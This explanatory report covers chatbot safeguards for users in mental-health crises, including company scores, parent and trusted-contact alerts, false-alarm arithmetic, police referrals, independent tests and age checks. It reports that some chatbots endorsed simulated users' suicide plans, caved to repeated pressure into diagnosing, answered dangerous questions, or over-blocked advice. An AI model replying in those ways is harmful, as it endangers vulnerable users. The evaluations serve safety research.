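OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on the October 2025 update. These clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated replies from different models and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, which it uses to train and test its models.

In one of its examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft above the house are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then leads the user through a calming exercise, which starts with naming five things they can see, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

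OpenAI also estimated how common such conversations are and how much its replies had improved:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hard test cases handled as intended, August 2025 version of GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| The same test, October 2025 version | 91% | 92% | 97% |
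| Fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. For suicide, that figure includes only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent.

OpenAI wrote the hard test cases, and its own automated systems graded the replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives nearly identical scores for psychosis and emotional reliance. It reports smaller gains on two self-harm tests, from 87% to 93% on suicidal intent and from 81% to 89% on requests for instructions, but doesn't include the rise from 77% to 91% for suicide.

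OpenAI also explains in the addendum that some of the August scores were so low because it built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Almost any new version would score better on questions chosen this way, even if it made new mistakes elsewhere. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because people with relevant training compared the models' replies. The clinicians still found many undesirable replies from the new model, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means that the model usually followed OpenAI's guide on questions where experts often disagree about the best reply.

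### Offering a helpline

ChatGPT suggests the 988 crisis line to users in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an online directory elsewhere. OpenAI trains the model to include these suggestions in its replies. Claude's banner comes from a separate system, so it can appear even if the model doesn't mention a helpline. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of services in more than 170 countries, supplies the banner's helpline details. Inflection AI's chatbot, Pi, also uses ThroughLine, according to the company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which it published to comply with a California law.

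Companies differ in how long they keep a crisis line's number on the screen. Google's Gemini now shows a panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line with one touch, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). Anthropic hides its banner for about two hours after showing it. Someone who has already read the number may find that less irritating, but they may need it again within the two hours.

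Companies also differ over whether the chatbot should keep talking. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared company policies in February 2026, ChatGPT offered sympathy and calming exercises along with crisis lines, while Google's policy was to direct high-risk users to crisis services without continuing the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off with a phone number may amount to abandoning them. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians to review its chatbot's replies to teenagers and is using their comments to stop it from ending these conversations too abruptly.

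Clinicians prefer a *warm handoff*, in which they personally connect a patient with the next source of help. Research cited by Saltz and Leibowicz found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for teenagers with depression and anxiety. A chatbot's helpline message is closer to an electronic referral. Anthropic does not send conversations to helplines. This protects users' privacy, but users have to make the call themselves and explain everything again to a stranger. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being taken to hospital against their will.

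### Alerting a parent or a friend

OpenAI began alerting parents in September 2025. When its software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company expects some false alarms but thinks it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

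The alerts now also cover signs of disordered eating and accounts that OpenAI has closed over conversations about violence. Parents get a brief description of the concern but never the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The alerts work only if parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Either can unlink them at any time, so a teenager can stop the alerts, although OpenAI tells the parent when this happens.

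Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Before an alert goes out, staff check every chat the software flags. If they cannot tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent anyway, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

Adults have no supervising parent, so OpenAI lets them choose someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

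1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.
3. If OpenAI's software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first, and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
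5. If they agree that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or in the app. The message explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It contains no part of the conversation.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The warning in the third step lets the user speak to their friend before OpenAI does, but the user could also close the chat and say no more. An hour is quick for a human review but far too slow for someone who is already hurting themselves. Isolated people, who are at higher risk of suicide, may have nobody to name.

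### Why most flags are false alarms

Each of these steps depends on a detector that has to find a few people among a great many. Suppose that a million people use a chatbot in a week and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. An invented detector catches 95% of those at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

- People at risk whom it flags: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425
- People not at risk whom it flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
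- Total: 11,410

Only about one in eight people the detector flags is at risk, even though it classifies 99% of users correctly. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where a very accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

This is a good result for a helpline message. With this detector, all but 75 of the people at risk see the phone number, and the nearly 10,000 others who see it can ignore it.

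Human review is more expensive. If each case takes five minutes, 11,410 cases take about 950 hours, or a week's work for 24 people. At ChatGPT's size in October 2025, the same rates would require about 19,000 reviewers. A company could have staff review only the highest-scoring flags, but it would then miss more people at risk.

Suppose that the company does review every case, and that its staff confirm 80% of the people who are at risk and wrongly confirm 4% of the others:

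| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Confirmed by staff | 1,140 | 399 | 74% |

About three-quarters of the confirmed cases are now correct, which may be good enough for a message asking a friend to check in. If the company called the police instead, officers would visit 399 people by mistake every week for each million users, or about 320,000 people a week for 800 million users.

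Even people correctly identified as being at high risk of suicide are not all in immediate danger. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre and estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A company that calls the police therefore needs evidence that someone is in danger now, which is much harder to find in a chat than evidence of despair.

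The same arithmetic casts doubt on OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. If its method wrongly counted one user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The method could also miss people who hide their intentions, so the true figure might be higher or lower. OpenAI says small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

### Reading and reporting private chats

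Many users were angry to learn in August 2025 that OpenAI scans conversations and may report threats to the police, as Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. People tell chatbots things they would expect a doctor to keep confidential. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that conversations with chatbots lack protections like those in American health privacy law, and that users often cannot tell how long a company keeps what they write or whether it trains models on it.

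OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. Its alerts to parents and trusted contacts do not include the conversation. Meta quotes Larry Magid, the head of the online safety group ConnectSafely, who had called for Meta to alert parents. He accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but argues that parents need to know if their child may be in danger.

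These replies deal with who sees a conversation, but monitoring could also make people less willing to talk. Some people already hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians to avoid being forced into hospital. In RAND's survey, nearly two-thirds of the young people who talked to a chatbot about their troubles had told nobody else. If they stopped confiding in it, nobody might notice that they needed help.

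Doctors and therapists face a similar choice, and may break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. They are trained to assess risk and work under a legal duty of care, with rules about when to act, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own rules.

### When to call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was considering an exception for teenagers whose lives were in imminent danger and whose parents it could not reach. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred chatbot users to the police over self-harm.

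In July 2026, Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its chatbot suggests that a teenage or adult user is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals in the previous year.

An emergency visit can save a life but can also do harm. People from minority groups may face a higher risk of police violence, and someone who has been hospitalized by force may avoid seeking help again.

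The argument over threats to others has centred on the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI banned the future attacker's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Eight months later the attacker, who was 18, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, according to DW. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canadian ministers that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required before calling the police (O'Leary, 2026).

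The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has software that looks for banned users who return, but it found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban without a police report may achieve little, because the person can open a new account and nobody outside the company knows about the warning signs.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria. The company may now report a user even if they have not discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. It would have reported the account under these rules. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and regular checks on its software's thresholds for detecting violence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology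 "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Looser criteria will also produce more mistakes. Mass shootings are far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so an even larger share of an equally accurate detector's alarms would be false. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that reporting users too often could distress young people if police turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson that criticises the company.

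British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company's reviewers had recommended a police referral and its leaders had refused. The province claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these allegations, and the claim about the phone call depends on what the police could have done so far in advance. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

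O'Leary's letter suggests that the old criteria were too strict, while the province blames OpenAI's leaders for overruling their own staff. The attacker's messages might help settle the question, but the company has refused to give them to the province.

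## Do crisis safeguards work in independent tests?

OpenAI wrote and graded the tests behind its scores for conversations about suicide. Universities, a consumer group and a government agency have since tested ChatGPT and its rivals independently. In most of these tests, the leading assistants suggest help when someone says plainly that they are thinking of suicide. They do much worse when the person only hints at it, turns down help or keeps talking for a long time. Companion apps do worse still, and some have encouraged simulated users to carry out a plan.

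### Companion apps and general assistants

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of companion apps and general assistants. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, worked on it with the research group FAR.AI. The researchers tested two companion apps and four general assistants through their public interfaces. On Character.AI, they tested three characters: a friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader.

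Liao and colleagues had a language model play six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, in 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. They describe five stages of risk, from no sign of danger to a suicide attempt, but tested only two, thinking about suicide and planning it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a plan or claiming to replace professional care, and seven kinds of protective behaviour. One reply could get several marks.

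| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The worst-performing chatbots became more harmful when the simulated users went from thinking about suicide to planning it. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful marks per conversation to 18, and Grok's from 8.9 to 15.1, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In one conversation, the widow told Replika that she was about to act on her plan, and it answered "Rest when you're ready". A content filter interrupted one Character.AI conversation in the 18th exchange, long after the user had begun describing a plan, but the chat then continued.

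The companion apps also rarely mentioned crisis services. They did so in 5.4% of conversations with users who were thinking about suicide and 17.9% of those with users who were planning it, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general assistants.

Grok's results show that a chatbot can detect a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but received five or more harmful marks in almost as many. It told the widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad" and offered to keep her company at three in the morning.

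These counts are rough. Six experts reviewed the definition of each behaviour, but they did not check GPT-5.4's marks. The marks also differ in seriousness: most of those against GPT-5.5 were for presenting itself as a substitute for other people, which is much less serious than helping with a plan. GPT-5.4 might favour a model from its own company, although it gave Claude a better result. Still, marking errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 92.5%.

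### Plain statements and hints

Chatbot safeguards now work most reliably when users state suicidal thoughts plainly. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. They used each model's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send messages straight to the model, and added no system prompt. Each conversation opened with a line clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide risk scale, such as "I have thought about killing myself". The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations.

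Teenagers often approach the subject less directly. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and Stanford University built a test for this, described in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve American clinicians wrote or reviewed 106 situations involving users aged 13 to 17 and helped define 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review.

The test's main innovation is its use of matched conversations. The researchers run a conversation up to a chosen point, copy it, and continue each copy with a different reply from the teenager, who might agree to talk to a parent in one and refuse in the other. Because the copies are identical up to that point, the researchers can see how the reply affects what the chatbot does next. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the chatbots. Mock and colleagues produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, using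 983 versions of the situations and 18 model configurations.

Each test was run twice, once without a system prompt and once with one. The prompt said that the user was a teenager and told the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence. With the prompt, the failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

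The prompt worked well against behaviour it named. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies were still only partly adequate. But telling the models that they were talking to a teenager evidently did little to help them recognise hints. They failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt. After a teenager mentioned recent self-harm, they failed to check for injury and suicidal intent about 75% of the time.

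These rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because one failure in any version of a situation counted as failing the criterion. In the matched conversations about accepting or declining help, models without the prompt failed roughly 20% to 24% of the time.

The reasoning that nine of the models wrote before replying gives some idea of why they miss hints. For 30% of opening messages with a warning sign, the reasoning mentioned the sign but did not treat it as a risk. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk altogether, and 58% of the time when it identified a risk but did not plan every step the situation required. When the reasoning planned every step, only 14% of replies failed.

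### After the user says no

In Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations, the user refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The chatbots' first replies had been nearly identical, but their responses to these refusals differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

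Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

A chatbot can keep referring a user to help without giving good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had moved to another subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Almost no chatbot tried to find out why the user was refusing. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them, a question that suicide prevention courses teach ordinary people to ask. The chatbots that were quickest to stop urging users to get help were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

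The simulated user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, whereas real people would explain themselves or change their minds. Nepal and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

Mock and colleagues found a similar weakness with a more flexible simulated user. Without the teenage prompt, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the simulated teenager refused outside help. In some cases a model identified a risk in its reasoning but put off a necessary step, nearly always because the teenager had already said no. Models also gave way on other limits when teenagers kept pushing. A simulated 16-year-old asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 six times whether nightmares about a violent aunt meant post-traumatic stress disorder. The model first said that it could not diagnose anyone, but by its seventh reply it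 called the disorder likely.

Chatbots have more chances to fail in longer conversations, and one bad reply tends to lead to another. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on 810 conversations, each up to ten exchanges long, between nine models and simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were safer for at least five more exchanges. A company that catches the first bad reply may therefore prevent several others.

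Newer models detect crises more consistently over long conversations, at least in some tests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later GPT-5-mini over ten exchanges. In the conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87.

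### Testing the app or the model

Tests that use an API leave out the filters, instructions and human reviewers that a company may add to its own app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study led by RAND, examined how much this matters. In early 2026, the researchers put 30 questions about suicide to each of five models. They asked each question 100 times through the company's website and 100 times through an API, for a total of 30,000 replies.

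Thirteen clinicians had already rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. For the six most dangerous, the models gave direct answers this often:

| Model | Company's website | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (ChatGPT) | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.7% | 43.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| All five | 4.6% | 24.8% |

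Overall, the companies' own websites appear about five times as safe as their APIs, but nearly all of that difference comes from Claude, Grok and Llama. Gemini's results were nearly the same on both, and ChatGPT answered more of these questions on its website than through the API. A business that builds its own app on one of these models gets the API version and has to add any further protection itself.

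A direct answer is sometimes the right one. When someone wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly every time through the API and never on its website. The website's extra layer, which blocked dangerous information, seems to have blocked advice as well. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage with someone who is suicidal can itself do harm. Their study tested only single messages, so it cannot show whether the website's protections last through a long conversation.

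Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tests whole products. For its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), its researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where the company offered them. The chatbots usually handled single, explicit messages well but did much worse in long conversations, where they missed warning signs spread over several messages. Meta objected that the test came before important updates, and another company said the test ignored safeguards such as parental notifications (Education Week, 2025).

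In October 2026 the group reported on ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August, and this time it tested notifications to parents. According to Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), most of the safeguards failed, and the service did not alert parents when testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm and suicide. The chatbot refused sexual role-play but failed on three of the five severe harms that the group treats as absolute limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. Because OpenAI's staff review a case before the company alerts a parent, an outsider cannot tell whether the software missed the danger or a reviewer dismissed it.

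### Why the results conflict

Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest conversations with repeated harmful behaviour in Singapore's test, but in another study Claude Opus 5.5 was the quickest of 17 chatbots to stop recommending outside help. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can avoid harmful replies and still stop recommending a helpline. Newer models can likewise be less harmful than older ones, as Weilnhammer and colleagues mostly found, and also stop recommending help sooner.

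Results also depend on whether researchers count harmful replies or harmful conversations. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, while the 76.7% in the Singapore study is a share of conversations. If each reply had an independent 15.2% chance of being harmful, 96% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one harmful reply. In practice harmful replies probably cluster, which would lower that percentage, and the two studies define harm differently.

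Test results differ even on whether chatbots suggest help. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that leading models in DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI, identified people's distress but failed to refer them to help in about 35% of conversations. Nepal and colleagues found hardly any such failures. The users in their test began by explicitly saying they wanted to die, and kept making such statements until the chatbot made a referral. The models in Scale AI's test did worst in conversations with several exchanges.

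Simulated users are another source of disagreement. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to provoke unsafe replies and usually ended a conversation once it produced one, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen mostly or very realistic, but no actual teenagers checked them.

Results also go out of date. The newest OpenAI model in the *Nature Medicine* study was GPT-5, which OpenAI had replaced several times before the study appeared. A system prompt can also change the results. *K-Bench* (Vowels et al., 2026) found that instructions to behave therapeutically helped some weaker models a great deal but had small and mixed effects on the leading ones.

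Clinicians disagree about what a good reply is, so better simulations would not settle every question. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning various replies were. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings was only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the AI judge's was slightly higher, at 0.49. The clinicians who worked on SAFE-Teen also disagreed, for instance over how to ask about danger without suggesting worries that the teenager had not raised. A difference of a few points between two chatbots therefore means little, but this disagreement is far too small to explain the gap between Claude and Character.AI.

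### What happens to the users

All these evaluations grade what a chatbot writes. Common Sense Media says it did not measure whether teenagers follow advice to get help or how they fare afterwards. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, also warns that its measures cannot show whether a reply would feel supportive or lead someone to seek help.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Surveys rely on people's own accounts, and without the conversations, nobody can check what the chatbots wrote or whether the adolescents did anything as a result.

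The evidence on helpline messages is indirect and not encouraging. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide went on to call it. Programmes that promote seeking help have improved people's attitudes towards it but, on average, have not made them more likely to seek it. People with worse symptoms are also less likely to accept help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. Showing only a phone number may therefore be least effective for the people in most danger.

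A blunt message could also make things worse if it leaves someone feeling dismissed, so some clinicians object to chatbots that end the conversation by giving a crisis line number. None of these studies tested this by showing real users different messages and tracking what they did. Companies could do so fairly easily, since they already control the wording and could count how many people tap the crisis line link.

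There is some evidence that chatbots can help. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews 11 studies from 2021 to 2025 and finds "meaningful efficacy" in chatbots that specialists designed for suicide care. It does not extend that finding to general assistants or to commercial apps that have not been clinically tested. In one of the studies, 48% of the commercial apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services.

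Apps sold as therapy can be unsafe too. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026) rated Wysa, a popular therapy app, an unacceptable risk because it missed psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. Two apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, did much better. When testers simulated a crisis, staff at both apps had a trained person on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. The institute that ran the test gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it controls its own findings.

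## How can a chatbot tell children from adults?

A chatbot can treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult only if its operator knows or guesses the user's age. *Age assurance* means any method of establishing that age. The operator can ask the user, study how they use their account, or check their face or an identity document. It can also rely on age information from the user's phone or from an organisation that already knows their birth date.

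### Asking for a birth date

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth when someone opens an account. This reveals little about the user, but a child can get round it by entering an earlier year. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the company's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age.

A user's stated age is still useful, because few adults claim to be 15. An operator mainly needs to check the people who say they are adults.

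### Estimating age from a face

For a face check, the user takes a selfie, and software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. Unlike face recognition, this does not identify the user, so the company can delete the selfie as soon as it has an estimate.

Age estimates from photographs of faces are too rough to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a continuing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. On good photographs of people aged 18 to 24, one of the most accurate algorithms was wrong by 2.2 years on average. Estimates for the same person also vary from one picture to the next. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, his estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended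 to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

Companies can allow for these errors by setting the bar well above the legal age. Under a rule called Challenge 25, the software lets through anyone who appears to be 25 or over and asks everyone else for more proof. Challenge 28 works the same way with a higher bar. NIST's results show how often 17-year-olds would get through, and how many adults would have to prove their age some other way:

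| Developer of the algorithm | 17-year-olds let through, Challenge 25 | Adults asked for more proof, Challenge 25 | 17-year-olds let through, Challenge 28 | Adults asked for more proof, Challenge 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 4.8% | 26.3% | 10.7% |

The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, which hides how often young adults would need a second check. Regula's algorithm estimated that only 12% of 20-year-olds were 25 or over, so the other 88% would have needed one. A chatbot popular with students would have to ask a much larger share of its adult users for proof of age than the table suggests.

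Accuracy also varies with sex and region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough guide to ethnicity. Regula's algorithm estimated that 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were 25 or over, compared with 0.3% of boys the same age born there and none of those born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms made this mistake more often with girls than with boys, so a service that relied on them would protect girls less.

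NIST has since tested newer algorithms. In its May 2026 update, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest error rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That margin is too wide to show that the best algorithms have improved on Idemia's 1.9%.

Selfies taken at home will probably produce more errors, because the photographs behind these figures came from immigration offices with standard equipment. On webcam pictures from border crossings, the average error of Yoti's algorithm for young adults rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. A teenager could also hold up a picture of someone older. NIST's test does not cover such tricks, and *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) notes that a working system usually needs separate software to detect them.

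### Checking an identity document

An identity document gives an exact date of birth. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a live selfie, so software can check that the two faces match. Most of the remaining errors come from forged documents and ones borrowed from someone who looks similar.

Checking identity documents reveals the most about users, since a passport contains a name, a photograph and a document number as well as a birth date. An operator can limit what it learns by having another company do the check and report only the result. But some adults have no valid document, and a rule that allowed no other proof of age would exclude them.

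### Passing an age from the device to the app

A phone or computer could also tell each app how old its user is. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025 but not yet in force, requires this in four steps:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the company that provides the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
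3. When someone downloads and opens an app that the law covers, the app's developer must request the bracket.
4. The operating system sends the bracket, but not the birth date. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, which can trigger duties under other laws.

The Act spares parents from entering a child's age in every app, and its separate age brackets would let a chatbot treat a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. It does not itself restrict what an app may show. A developer or operating system provider that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional.

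The law doesn't require proof of age, so the signal is only as accurate as the age entered in the first step. A parent who sets up a child's phone will probably enter the right age. A teenager who sets up their own phone can lie once and appear to be an adult in every app. Families also share devices, a problem that Governor Gavin Newsom raised when he signed the law. The law concerns apps, so a chatbot opened in a web browser may get no signal.

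Volunteers who maintain free operating systems objected that they could not build the required software, and several projects announced they would not comply. In July 2026, California's legislature passed an amendment that exempts operating systems whose licences let anyone copy, change and share them. A teenager who installs one of these systems could therefore avoid the signal.

### Proving an age without giving a name

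Cryptography can in principle check age as accurately as an identity document while protecting privacy much better. An organisation that has already checked someone's birth date, such as a licensing agency, puts a digital credential on their phone. The credential has a digital signature that anyone can check but only the issuer can produce.

When a chatbot requires proof of age, the phone calculates a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of data showing that the phone holds a validly signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago. The phone sends this proof instead of the credential, so the operator learns nothing else about the credential. In a well-designed system, the issuer does not learn which services the person uses, and two services cannot tell that the same person visited both. Simpler systems send the same signed "over 18" token each time, which would let services link the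 visits.

The credential doesn't prove who is holding the phone, so a teenager who borrows a parent's unlocked phone could pass. People without official documents may also be unable to get a credential.

### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI chose *age prediction*, which means inferring someone's age from how they use their account, so most users don't have to do anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the method's introduction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026.

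The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from the general topics they talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their patterns of use over time, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. None of these is strong evidence alone, so the system combines them. A student and a parent helping with homework may both ask about algebra, and a nurse on night shifts may be online at the same hours as a teenager who can't sleep. The system's estimate can override the date of birth the user gave.

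Since August 2026, users whom the system classifies as under 18 have received ChatGPT for Teens. This version shows no adverts and limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, when a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teenage version, the account stays open and the user receives an email and a message in ChatGPT inviting them to verify their age. They can ignore the invitation and keep the restrictions, or remove the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Users may cover the document's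 number before they photograph it.

Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but never the selfie or document. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. This verification option is not available to every account.

OpenAI's public descriptions of the system do not include its error rates. The best-known figure is from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time (cited in Keegan, *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*). OpenAI has continued to refine the system, so the rate may have changed.

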